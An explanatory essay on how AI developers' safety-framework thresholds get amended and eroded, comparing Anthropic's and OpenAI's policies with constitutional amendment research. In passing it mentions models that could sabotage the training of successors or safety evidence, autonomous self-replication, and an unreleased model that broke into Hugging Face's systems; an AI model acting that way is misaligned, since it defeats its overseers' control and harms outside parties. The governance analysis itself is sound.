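# How to write amendment rules for AI oversight thresholds so that they are not gradually loosened

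## What oversight thresholds are and how they get changed

An oversight threshold is a stated level of capability, computing power or risk at which the developer of an AI system must test more strictly, add safeguards, report to someone, or stop. Companies that build the most advanced models set such thresholds for themselves in published policies called safety frameworks, and legislators set others by statute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. They add that these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

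The people who wrote the early oversight thresholds were guessing about models that did not exist yet, and some of their guesses were likely to be wrong. No threshold is final, so each framework needs an amendment rule, which is a procedure for changing its thresholds. The rule has to allow corrections and prevent erosion. A correction is a change, in either direction, that new evidence about risk or measurement justifies. Erosion is a loss of protection over time that no such evidence justifies. A rule that makes changes too easy lets a company under commercial pressure gradually weaken a sound threshold, while one that makes them too hard keeps mistaken thresholds in place, including those that were too lax from the start.

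### Three kinds of threshold

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Capability thresholds stay close to the harm that people worry about, but somebody has to judge whether a model meets the description, and words like "many" and "novel" are not defined numerically.

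A threshold based on computing power can be set as a number in advance, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it starts. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version required a comprehensive round of testing after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model following its initial training. Effective compute multiplies the growth in raw computing power by the growth in algorithmic efficiency, so three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient make a ninefold rise. It includes efficiency because raw computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the faster algorithms improve, the less accurate that proxy is. Anthropic has since dropped the trigger and now reports on risk every three to six months,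 with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. Legislators rely on computing power more than companies do.

The remaining kind of threshold depends on where a system is used. One row of Anthropic's current table covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets, if they are also moderately capable of autonomy and subterfuge. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety, and later perhaps in government. A developer can cross this kind of threshold without training a new model. For example, a model that only answers homework questions would fall below the threshold, but might exceed it if given control of a laboratory's training code.

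### The "if this, then that" form

Safety frameworks set out which safeguards a model needs if it reaches a given level. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This conditional form is appealing partly because people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if they arrive.

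OpenAI first had to apply the Critical condition in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold and that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

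On 18 August, while this was going on, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives as background the finding about Astra and a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI presented its changes as part of a general tightening, and it had written in 2025 that it expected to revise the text before any model reached Critical. The rewrite is therefore not evidence of erosion, but it does show when amendments tend to come up. OpenAI was revising its thresholds in the same weeks it was applying one of them to its most capable model, when it knew far more about the risk than in 2023 and had far more to lose from a strict rule.

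An amendment can change either the "if" or the "then" of a threshold. Raising the level in the "if" means that fewer models reach it. Weakening the "then" keeps the level the same but requires less once a model reaches it, so anyone who watches only the capability levels will miss the change. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework moved a demanding security standard from the company's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

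### The parts of an amendment rule

A complete amendment rule has six parts: a proposer, an approver, a majority, a period of notice, a duty to give reasons, and a rule for changing the rule itself. Drafters often leave some of them out.

Whoever can propose changes decides what gets voted on. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee who runs the policy) propose changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, allows seven offices or groups to propose an update, including the heads of two safety teams and the general counsel. A short list of proposers keeps out ill-considered changes, but also any tightening that the people on the list do not want.

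The approver is the person or body that must agree to a change, not just be consulted about it. For example, Anthropic's board approves changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, so under that clause the trust can object to a change but cannot block it.

A majority is the share of the approver's votes that a change requires. Neither company's documents specify one. The boards presumably vote on these changes as they do on other business, which would normally require just over half the votes.

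Notice is the time between when a change is announced and when it takes effect, during which employees, regulators or outside researchers can object. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version on or before its effective date, so it can give no notice. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its legal-compliance framework within 30 days after making them, so people outside the company may not learn of a change until a month after it is made.

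Outsiders need to know the reasons for a change to tell whether it corrects a threshold or erodes it. OpenAI promises to publish justifications for material updates to its framework. Anthropic promises only to record the differences between versions. It usually explains them in its change log too, but it could stop without breaking that promise. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without an explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe, which could well be right, but readers have to guess.

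Drafters most easily forget the rule for changing the amendment rule itself. Suppose a board has nine members and needs six votes to loosen a threshold, but can amend that voting requirement with five. Five members who want a looser threshold can lower the requirement to five at one meeting and loosen the threshold at the next. Anthropic's amendment rule is part of the policy it governs and has no special protection, so it can be changed by the same procedure as a threshold.

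### How commercial pressure works

The pressure to loosen does not depend on anyone's bad faith. It comes from the way a threshold distributes costs and benefits.

The developer bears the costs of oversight immediately. During the Astra episode, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. These costs show up in a budget within the quarter, and they matter more if a rival does not have to bear them.

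The benefits of oversight thresholds come later and go to everyone. OpenAI's thresholds guard against what it calls severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the people harmed would not be the company's shareholders, and many would not be its customers. When a safeguard works, nobody can point to the disaster it prevented.

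As an invented example, suppose a safeguard costs a developer $100 million and lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is $500 million, five times the cost. If the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its share of that benefit is $25 million. Dropping the safeguard leaves the developer $75 million better off in expectation and everyone else $475 million worse off. An executive who looks only at the company's accounts would correctly conclude that requiring the safeguard costs the company four times its expected benefit to the company.

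A chief executive who may propose or decide changes to a safety framework also answers for revenue, and usually hears about revenue more often than about safety. Anthropic concedes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A threshold is easy to adopt while the models it covers are years away. It becomes a burden when a model is about to reach it, which is also when people are most likely to reopen the text. Commercial pressure can also affect oversight without any amendment. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite partly by saying that the old framework had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a burdensome threshold.

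Other forces push the opposite way. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but argues that a race to the top can counteract it. He says recruits choose the company with the better safety practices and tell its rivals why, and the rivals then take an interest in those practices. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He is an interested party, but Anthropic's conduct offers some support for his account. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company can evidently resist commercial pressure,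 but whether it does depends on its leaders at the time, and an amendment rule matters most when those leaders would rather not resist.

### Why compare constitutions, and where the comparison is weak

Constitutions pose a similar problem, and countries have been working on it for much longer. A constitution is meant to bind the people who apply it. If a parliament could rewrite the constitution as easily as it passes a budget, it could remove any limit it disliked. Most constitutions therefore set a special procedure for their own amendment. In the United States, two thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, but three quarters of the states must ratify it, so Congress cannot approve its own proposals. A constitution has the same parts as a safety framework, and for the same reason. People write both at a calm moment to restrain whoever holds power when exceeding the limits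 becomes tempting.

The comparison with constitutions is also useful because safety frameworks have existed for only about three years, at a dozen or so companies, which is too little experience to show which amendment rules work. Nearly every country has a constitution, amendment procedures differ widely, and some of the records go back two centuries. Scholars can use these records to study whether harder procedures lead to fewer amendments or whether politicians find ways around them.

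The comparison with constitutions is weakest where it relies on institutions that companies lack. Voters can remove a government that tampers with the constitution, but the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote on the company's board. Employees and customers can leave, which puts some pressure on the company, but they leave for many reasons and seldom over the wording of a policy.

Companies also have few independent bodies that can block a change. In a country, a constitutional court can strike down a law that breaches the constitution, and a second chamber can refuse to pass a bill. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures, and outside experts review its risk reports in some cases, but none of these reviewers can overturn a decision. Williams and Freund observe that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress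 and decides what to redact. A procedure that works in a country because a court enforces it may be much less effective in a company. The comparison with constitutions fits thresholds in statutes better, because legislatures answer to voters and courts.

The last weakness of the comparison with constitutions is speed. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times in more than two centuries. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, revised it twice in April and once in May (Anthropic, 2026), and revised it again in July. This pace alone is not a sign of erosion, since several of the changes were clarifications and one gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. The subject itself changes within months, and an amendment procedure that took a year or more for ratification would have left OpenAI's 2025 text, including any mistakes in it, in force long after Astra's release.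 Constitutions are therefore likely to be a better guide for AI companies on who must agree to a change than on how long the change should take.

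## Erosion, correction and drift: telling them apart

Whether Anthropic's five versions of 2026 weakened its framework depends on the reasons for each change. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once untrained people, helped by its model, can complete 30% of the steps in a laboratory exercise that stands in for making a biological weapon. The developer then raises the figure to 40%. The change is a correction if a careful trial has shown that the exercise is easier than the real work, so that 40% indicates the level of danger everyone thought 30% did, but it is erosion if the developer raised the figure because its next model is going to score 35%.

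Now suppose the developer leaves the figure at 30%, but cheap machines that perform many of the remaining steps come onto the market. A model that scores 25% is now as dangerous as one that scored 30% used to be, but the rule doesn't require a safeguard. This is drift, where a rule's effect changes because the world has changed and its text has not. Drift can also make a rule stricter than its authors intended. When drift lowers protection and no evidence shows that the lower level is safe, it is a form of erosion, even though nobody has amended the rule.

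The political scientist Jacob Hacker used the term "drift" in the early 2000s to describe American social policy. Most large welfare programmes had survived open attempts to cut them, but they covered a shrinking share of the risks families faced because jobs, households and medical costs had changed. The minimum wage is a simple example of drift. The federal rate stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2024 while consumer prices rose by nearly half, so it lost almost a third of its purchasing power. Hacker argued that people who want less protection can get it by blocking updates, without having to win a vote for repeal.

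### Five ways to lose protection

An amended text is the easiest loss to see, because somebody has to approve it and readers can compare the versions.

A developer can also keep a rule's wording and redefine one of its terms. Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard is a set of protections against model theft. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop certain kinds of insider. The term "ASL-3 security" therefore meant a lower level of protection in June than it had in April.

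Changes in measurement are harder to spot. How capable a model appears depends on how hard testers try to draw out its abilities. A model that solves a task on 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. The same model could therefore fall below a threshold if testers allow one attempt and above it if they allow ten. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, including allowing several attempts and keeping the best. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

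Protection also disappears when nobody applies the rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, in February 2026. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". Failing to apply a rule can be worse than openly loosening it, because outsiders keep relying on the text. Williams and Freund say that, on balance, they would rather a company were honest about its constraints than left commitments in place that it will not follow. But they worry that other developers will use Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

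The remaining route is drift, which happens to a fixed computing-power threshold as algorithms improve. Anthropic's reporting already provides a smaller example. Since July 2026, a Risk Report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the August report used the full 30 days. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger thezvi remarks that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems long. If models improve faster next year, a report with the same 30-day lag will leave out more developments.

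An amendment rule governs changes to the text. It can cover redefined terms if its drafters extend it to the footnotes, and changes in measurement if the framework specifies the methods. It cannot correct failures in practice, such as a filter that somebody left off. A rule that makes every amendment very difficult also makes drift worse, because repairing an outdated threshold requires an amendment too.

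### A test for erosion

Developers seldom give commercial reasons for loosening a safety rule, so outsiders need some way to judge the reasons they do give. One test is whether the developer would have made the change on the same evidence if complying with the rule took none of its own money or time and did not reduce its sales or its lead over rivals. Harm that the rule does to other people still counts as a reason for the change, for example when a filter refuses to answer a vaccine researcher. To apply the test, a reader can cross out the published reasons that depend on the developer's own losses and see whether the rest support the change.

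The correction in the laboratory example passes the test because, even if safeguards were free, a developer would want its threshold to work as intended and would want to stop refusing biologists for no reason. Raising the figure to make room for the next model does not pass.

Some loosenings fail the test even though new evidence about risk justifies them. Suppose better trials show that the hypothetical $100 million safeguard from the previous section lowers the chance of disaster by only a hundredth as much as everyone thought. Its expected benefit falls from $500 million to $5 million, so the developer should drop it and spend the money on something that works better. But if the safeguard had been free, the developer would have kept it for the $5 million benefit, so dropping it fails the test.

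I would treat a failure as a reason to ask for the full calculation, including everybody's losses, rather than fix this problem by relaxing the test. The developer could easily produce that calculation in this example, but could not with the original figures.

A tightening that is only for show causes the opposite problem, because it passes the test of whether the developer would have made the change if compliance were free. Suppose a developer adds a safety evaluation that every model in the industry already passes. Compliance is already free, so the developer would certainly have made the change. It is more useful here to ask what the developer will have to do differently, and in what foreseeable situation. One of Anthropic's changes in July 2026 is a mild example. The company must now disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report, and it notes that its previous report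 already met this standard. The new duty changed nothing that summer, but it still has some value because Anthropic would now have to break or publicly amend its policy to hide a redaction.

Tightenings that require little of a developer are mostly harmless on their own, but the developer can publish one alongside a real loosening and describe the package as an improvement. Each change therefore needs to be judged separately.

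The test's main weakness is that nobody can observe what a company would have done if its costs had been different. Timing is probably the best outside clue, since a developer gains most from relaxing a threshold just before a release. thezvi accepts that developers should sometimes loosen rules on good evidence, since rules that could never be loosened could never be strict. But thezvi wants a much higher bar for loosening than the current one, above all for changes that respond to a pending event. Developers, in thezvi's view, should be willing to bear real costs under a threshold even after they decide it is foolish, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a threshold should not count.

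thezvi expects a leading developer today to modify or get round any threshold that an apparently harmless model crosses, and also to act on an obvious danger that its thresholds miss. If that is right, protection depends on the judgement of whoever runs the company, and the written thresholds add fairly little. thezvi also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far shown good judgement in deciding what to release.

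### Why small steps need a fixed baseline

Reviewing each change separately can miss a large cumulative loss, even when every review is honest. Suppose a framework forbids any single change that removes more than 10% of a safety margin, meaning the distance between what the rule allows and the point where serious harm becomes likely. If a developer makes ten changes that each remove 7% of the remaining margin, about 48% of the original margin is left (0.93^10 ≈ 0.48). Every change passes the 10% test, so no one has to justify losing more than half the margin.

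This can happen without anyone planning it. The people who approve the seventh change compare it with the sixth version, which they are used to, and some of them joined the company after the fourth version. At Anthropic's pace in 2026, ten changes might not take long.

Measuring each change against the original baseline as well as the last version fixes this. The second change in the example brings the total loss from the original to 13.5%, so it fails the 10% test and the developer has to justify the whole loss.

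The comparison with the last version is still necessary because it catches large cuts that the comparison with the original can miss. Suppose the developer has tightened its rules over the years, raising a margin from 100 to 150. A single change that cuts the margin to 95 would pass the comparison with the original, since it is only 5% lower, but it would remove 37% of the current protection.

The drawback of a fixed baseline is that the original threshold may have been wrong. If good evidence shows that it was, the baseline should move, or every later change will be measured against a known mistake. But a developer that can reset the baseline whenever it likes will again be comparing each version with the last one. Resetting it should therefore require at least as much scrutiny as a large loosening.

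Most thresholds are written in words, so nobody can calculate the percentage by which they have changed. The equivalent is to keep the original wording, list every departure from it, and judge the departures together. Anthropic already does parts of this. It promises that its classifiers for weapons misuse will be at least as robust as its *initial* ones, which are a fixed baseline. Its threshold for novel weapons compares what a team could do using the model with what the same team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that fixed date, a developer could compare each model with its predecessor and find only a small increase each time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, and preserves the original wording of each.

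For the framework as a whole, however, Anthropic mostly compares each version with the one before. Its list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for five of the eight updates, but not for the two largest, those of October 2024 and February 2026. The section on policy changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers only those made since the previous Risk Report. Readers who want to know how the current policy differs from the first one have to compare the two themselves.

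A fixed baseline does not prevent drift either, because classifiers as robust as those of 2025 will protect less if attackers get better at evading them. A promise about results, such as how much skilled effort it takes to defeat the classifiers, would resist drift better than a promise about the classifiers themselves.

### Anthropic's change log

Anthropic's public log covers every version since the first, so it is a good record for testing these ideas. In mid-November, the latest version listed was still 3.4, from July 2026. The table shows the main changes. Anthropic does not label them as looser or tighter, so the last column is a judgement about whether the new text requires less or more of the company.

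| Date and version | Change | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 (1.0) | First version | None needed | Baseline |
| October 2024 (2.0) | Autonomous replication becomes a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and preparation, and no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | At the levels first considered, these abilities would not call for ASL-3 | Looser |
| October 2024 (2.0) | Interval for comprehensive testing goes from three months to six | Three months made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones | Looser |
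| October 2024 (2.0) | A reasoned case that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests named in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious | Mixed |
| March 2025 (2.1) | New threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Tighter |
| March 2025 (2.1) | A review of all thresholds at each upgrade replaces the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels | Mixed |
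| May 2025 (2.2) | ASL-3 security excludes sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the threats in question | Looser |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Complete rewrite, which drops the promise to pause regardless of rivals and adds Risk Reports and Roadmaps | One developer cannot control the risk from a whole industry | Mixed |
| April 2026 (3.2) | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | None in the log | Tighter |
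| May 2026 (3.3) | Novel-weapons threshold now depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts | To track the threat of concern better | Probably looser |
| July 2026 (3.4) | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all with regular clearance | Some material is highly sensitive, and the company is growing | Looser |
| July 2026 (3.4) | Anthropic must disclose redactions in public Risk Reports | None in the log | Tighter |

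The replication checkpoint looks more like a correction than erosion. Autonomous replication means a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Anthropic explains that it made this ability a trigger in 2023 partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It later concluded that the early stages of the ability did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Neither reason depends on what the safeguards cost. But Anthropic cites no new experiment in the log for this change of mind, so readers have to trust its reasoning.

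The longer testing interval is harder to judge. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and said the delay had allowed better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months. If testing had required no resources, Anthropic could have tested thoroughly every three months, so the change fails the criterion as stated. But a company cannot hire skilled testers quickly, and one good round may protect people better than two hurried ones.

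Anthropic could have supported that argument by writing stricter testing methods into the same version. Instead, it replaced two numerical requirements with a general duty to match the effort a real attacker would make, which could turn out stricter or laxer. One requirement set how much computing power testers had to use to draw out a model's abilities, and the other set a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic had also admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and said that nobody yet knew how to predict such a buffer with confidence. So on two points it fell short of a rule and then relaxed it. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, and it judged the risk in each case to be minimal. But a developer that misses a deadline learns mainly how hard it is to meet, and much less about whether it was the right deadline.

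The insider exclusion of May 2025 is the strongest candidate for erosion in the table. Anthropic had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and it then extended the exclusion to less sophisticated ones and to sophisticated insiders who work for no state. Anthropic argues that the weapons threat at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters on almost any question, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, and the company's other main worry at this level, sabotage by an AI system from within, generally doesn't involve theft.

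This is a reasonable argument for giving insider theft a low priority. It does not show that protection against insiders is worthless, and a company that could have had that protection without extra work or expense would surely have kept it. Anthropic also cites nothing it had learned since it last revised the policy in March. The timing is also bad, because the new footnote took effect on 14 May and Anthropic activated the standard for its new model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May. A company that cannot meet a standard in time can delay the release, release the model and admit the gap, or change the standard, and only changing the standard leaves no visible failure.

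The stated reason for the May 2026 revision of the weapons threshold is too short to test. Under the current text, a model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will now look only at that path and miss others. If it does, the change loosens the threshold. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how its current models fare under both the old and new wording.

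Narrowing access to unredacted reports removes part of a safeguard. Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading, and fewer employees will now be able to do so. Part of the reason for the change passes the cost-free test, because some details in a report on weapons and security could be dangerous if they leaked. All staff with regular clearance still receive a minimally redacted version. But the figure of 200 is open to drift because it becomes a smaller share of staff as the company grows, from one in ten at 2,000 employees to one in fifty at 10,000.

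The trust's new powers tighten oversight, because Anthropic now needs the trust's approval to choose a reviewer. Their effect depends on how the trust uses them, and thezvi notes that the trust did not request an outside review of the August 2026 report.

In 2023, Anthropic began with tests named in advance, an automatic trigger, numerical buffers and lists of required controls. It now relies mainly on arguments about risk that its own executives judge. This trend is easy to miss when reading the log one version at a time. Anthropic gave flexibility as a reason for each change, often a good one, since several of the early rules were crude. Together, the changes leave outsiders with fewer fixed points for detecting further loosening, but give them much more information in exchange. thezvi, who was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, now thinks that Anthropic reveals a lot in them that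 it did not have to. I do not think we can tell from the log whether total protection has gone up or down, but it now depends more on somebody reading the reports and objecting.

Since July, the notable changes have happened outside the policy's text. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but that was a finding under the existing policy. Later that month, the company said it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Both steps make the company's practice stricter than its policy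 requires. Amodei hopes to formalise such measures over time. Until then, Anthropic could drop the 14-day wait without a board vote or a change log entry, and a comparison with any version of the policy, including the first, would show no loss.

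## Amendment difficulty and whether it matters

The obvious way to stop a series of small loosenings is to make the policy harder to amend. Constitutional scholars use the term "amendment difficulty" for how hard the formal procedure makes it to change a text, given the same demand for change. Amendment difficulty is hard to measure, mainly because nobody can observe demand directly. If politicians rarely amend a constitution, the procedure may be strict, or they may be content with the text. Political scientists have tried to separate these explanations since at least the 1990s, and they still disagree about whether strict procedures reduce the number of amendments at all.

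### Measuring difficulty

A constitution can make amendment harder by requiring a large majority, the agreement of several bodies, a delay, or an election between two votes. To compare countries, scholars have to combine these requirements into one number.

Donald Lutz's 1994 index covered the 50 American states and 32 countries. Lutz divided each amendment procedure into steps, such as a legislative vote or a referendum, gave each step points for how demanding it was, and added up the points. Arend Lijphart's simpler 1999 scheme has four categories, depending on whether an amendment needs an ordinary majority, more than that but less than two thirds, exactly two thirds, or more than two thirds. The scheme is easy to apply but gives little weight to the number of bodies that have to agree.

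The political scientist Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, tried to count both the majorities and the bodies that an amendment needs. The measure adds up the share of votes required from each elected veto player, where a veto player is a person or body that can block a change by withholding agreement. A simple majority in parliament counts as 0.50, for example, and a referendum adds another 0.50. Smaller hurdles, such as a quorum or a second reading, add 0.01 each, and an alternative amendment route subtracts 0.01. A second chamber counts only to the extent that its party composition differs from the first chamber's, because the same parties would vote the same way in both.

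Germany and Greece show how far these measures can disagree. Germany requires two thirds of all members in each of its two chambers. Tsebelis measures the gap between the chambers by squaring the difference in each party's share, adding up the squares and taking the square root, which gave 0.281 at the end of 2013. Germany's score is therefore 2/3 × 1.281, or about 0.854, plus 0.01 because the two thirds must be of all members and not only of those present. Greece has one chamber. Three fifths of one parliament must vote for a revision, and after a general election more than half of the next parliament must approve it, so the score is 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. (Two small adjustments cancel out.)

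Lijphart's categories rank Germany above Greece in amendment difficulty, because Germany requires a two-thirds majority and Greece three fifths. A points rule that Rafael La Porta and colleagues published in 2004 also ranks Germany higher. Under this rule, a constitution gets one point for each approval an amendment needs from the legislature, the head of state or a referendum. It gets another point for each of four further requirements: a majority above 66%, approval by both houses, approval by two successive legislatures, and approval by most of the state legislatures.

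| | Germany | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Two thirds of all members in each of two chambers | Three fifths of one parliament, an election, then more than half of the next parliament |
| Lijphart's categories (1 to 4) | At least 3 | 2 |
| La Porta's points | 3 | 2 |
| Tsebelis's index | 0.864 | 1.10 |

The German parliament has amended its constitution more than sixty times since 1949, and Greek parliaments have amended theirs four times since 1975. This fits Tsebelis's ranking, but the reason may be one that the index barely covers. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (Contiades and Fotiadou, 2016) points out that Greece must also wait five years between revisions. The wait directly limits how often Greece can amend, but the worked score of 1.10 omits it, and the index would count it as a small hurdle worth 0.01.

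Indexes of amendment difficulty often disagree. When Tom Ginsburg and James Melton compared them in pairs, only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5, and one pair had a negative correlation, meaning that countries that scored high on one index tended to score low on the other. Any claim about whether strict procedures work therefore depends partly on which index a scholar uses.

### Rules or culture

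In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) proposed that the real difference between countries is amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about how desirable amendment is, regardless of the issue or the pressure for change. People in some countries treat the constitution as almost sacred, and people in others treat it as an ordinary law that needs regular maintenance.

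No suitable surveys of these attitudes existed, so Ginsburg and Melton instead used the rate at which each country had amended its *previous* constitution, with a zero for countries on their first. They tested this rate alongside features of the formal amendment procedure, using data on 790 past and present constitutions from democracies and dictatorships. The previous constitution's amendment rate predicted the current one's. The features of the procedure were "never statistically significant", and stricter rules were often associated with more amendments.

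Other scholars took this result as a reason to stop trying to measure formal rules. Tsebelis disagrees on both theoretical and statistical grounds. His theoretical objection is that the old amendment rate is a poor measure of culture. Politicians made those amendments under rules that may no longer apply, so it is unclear why the old rate should affect a decision today. If the old rate does matter, it is because both rates come from the same country, which makes the old rate an earlier value of what the study is trying to explain.

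The statistical objection follows from that. Suppose a country with a strict amendment procedure amends its constitution twice in fifty years. It then adopts a new constitution with the same procedure and again makes two amendments in fifty years. The old rate predicts the new one perfectly, so a regression that includes the old rate leaves nothing for the procedure to explain, even if the procedure caused both rates. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake, Cozza and colleagues, 2023) reports that countries do often keep the amendment rule when they replace a constitution.

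The United States is a real example of the same confusion. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that American amendment culture counts as "fossilized" on this measure because the country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended. But the Articles required every state to consent to an amendment, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal defeated a proposal to let Congress tax imports, which most of the other states wanted. Ginsburg and Melton's method therefore gives American culture a zero in large part because the amendment rule was extremely strict.

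Culture may still matter, but researchers cannot use the 790 constitutions to separate the effect of a habit from the effect of an unchanged rule.

Tsebelis then ran a different test on 94 democracies, leaving out dictatorships because their rulers can ignore the constitution. He compared each country's score on the veto-player index with the share of its democratic years in which it passed an amendment. The average democracy passed one in 28% of those years. Countries with stricter rules amended less often, and this pattern was unlikely to be due to chance. A country one standard deviation stricter than another had an amendment rate about a third of a standard deviation lower.

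The correlation of about −0.335 is moderate. It implies that the index accounts for around 11% of the variation in amendment rates (0.335² ≈ 0.11), with the rest due to other factors, including culture, politics and measurement error.

Tsebelis has a good explanation for why amendment difficulty only loosely predicts amendment rates. A strict procedure keeps amendments rare almost regardless of what politicians want, whereas under a lenient one, amendments depend on whether anybody wants them. Countries with strict rules should therefore all have low amendment rates, while those with lenient rules should range from low to high, and the data show this pattern. The pattern helps explain why studies that compared only averages had found so little.

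Tsebelis asked experts on each country to sort its amendments into fundamental, significant and minor ones, and found stronger statistical evidence for the pattern after removing the minor ones. This makes sense, since politicians have less reason to fight over a technical correction. The ratings are fairly rough, though, because some countries had only one expert.

This study's main weakness as causal evidence is that countries choose their own amendment rules. A country whose politicians value stability may write a strict rule and amend rarely, but it might have amended just as rarely under a lenient rule. Comparing countries at one point in time cannot rule this out. Ruling it out would require cases in which a country changed its amendment rule while little else changed, and such cases are rare.

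### Two attempts to measure culture better

Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, replaced the previous constitution's amendment rate with measures of national culture unrelated to constitutions. They studied up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries, using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey-based indexes. Amendment rates were higher in more individualistic societies and lower in those where people are uncomfortable with uncertainty. Once they took these traits into account, the previous constitution's amendment rate was no longer a reliable predictor.

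This is further evidence against Ginsburg and Melton's stand-in for culture, but it supports their broader idea that culture matters. It does not show that individualism causes amendments. Blake and colleagues point out that Hofstede's data came from employees of IBM subsidiaries in the 1960s and 1970s, and that using the data assumes a country's culture stays constant. A fixed score cannot explain why a country amends more in one decade than in another. Individualistic countries also differ from others in wealth, law and history, and with 54 countries it is hard to rule out all the other explanations.

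Blake and colleagues looked instead at social capital, which they define as civic participation and trust. They reason that people who want an amendment have to form a coalition, persuade opponents and reassure voters, all of which is easier where people join groups and trust institutions. For example, India and Spain both have lenient amendment rules by Tsebelis's measure, but India amends its constitution more than ten times as often. Indians also report far more confidence in their government, courts and parties than Spaniards do.

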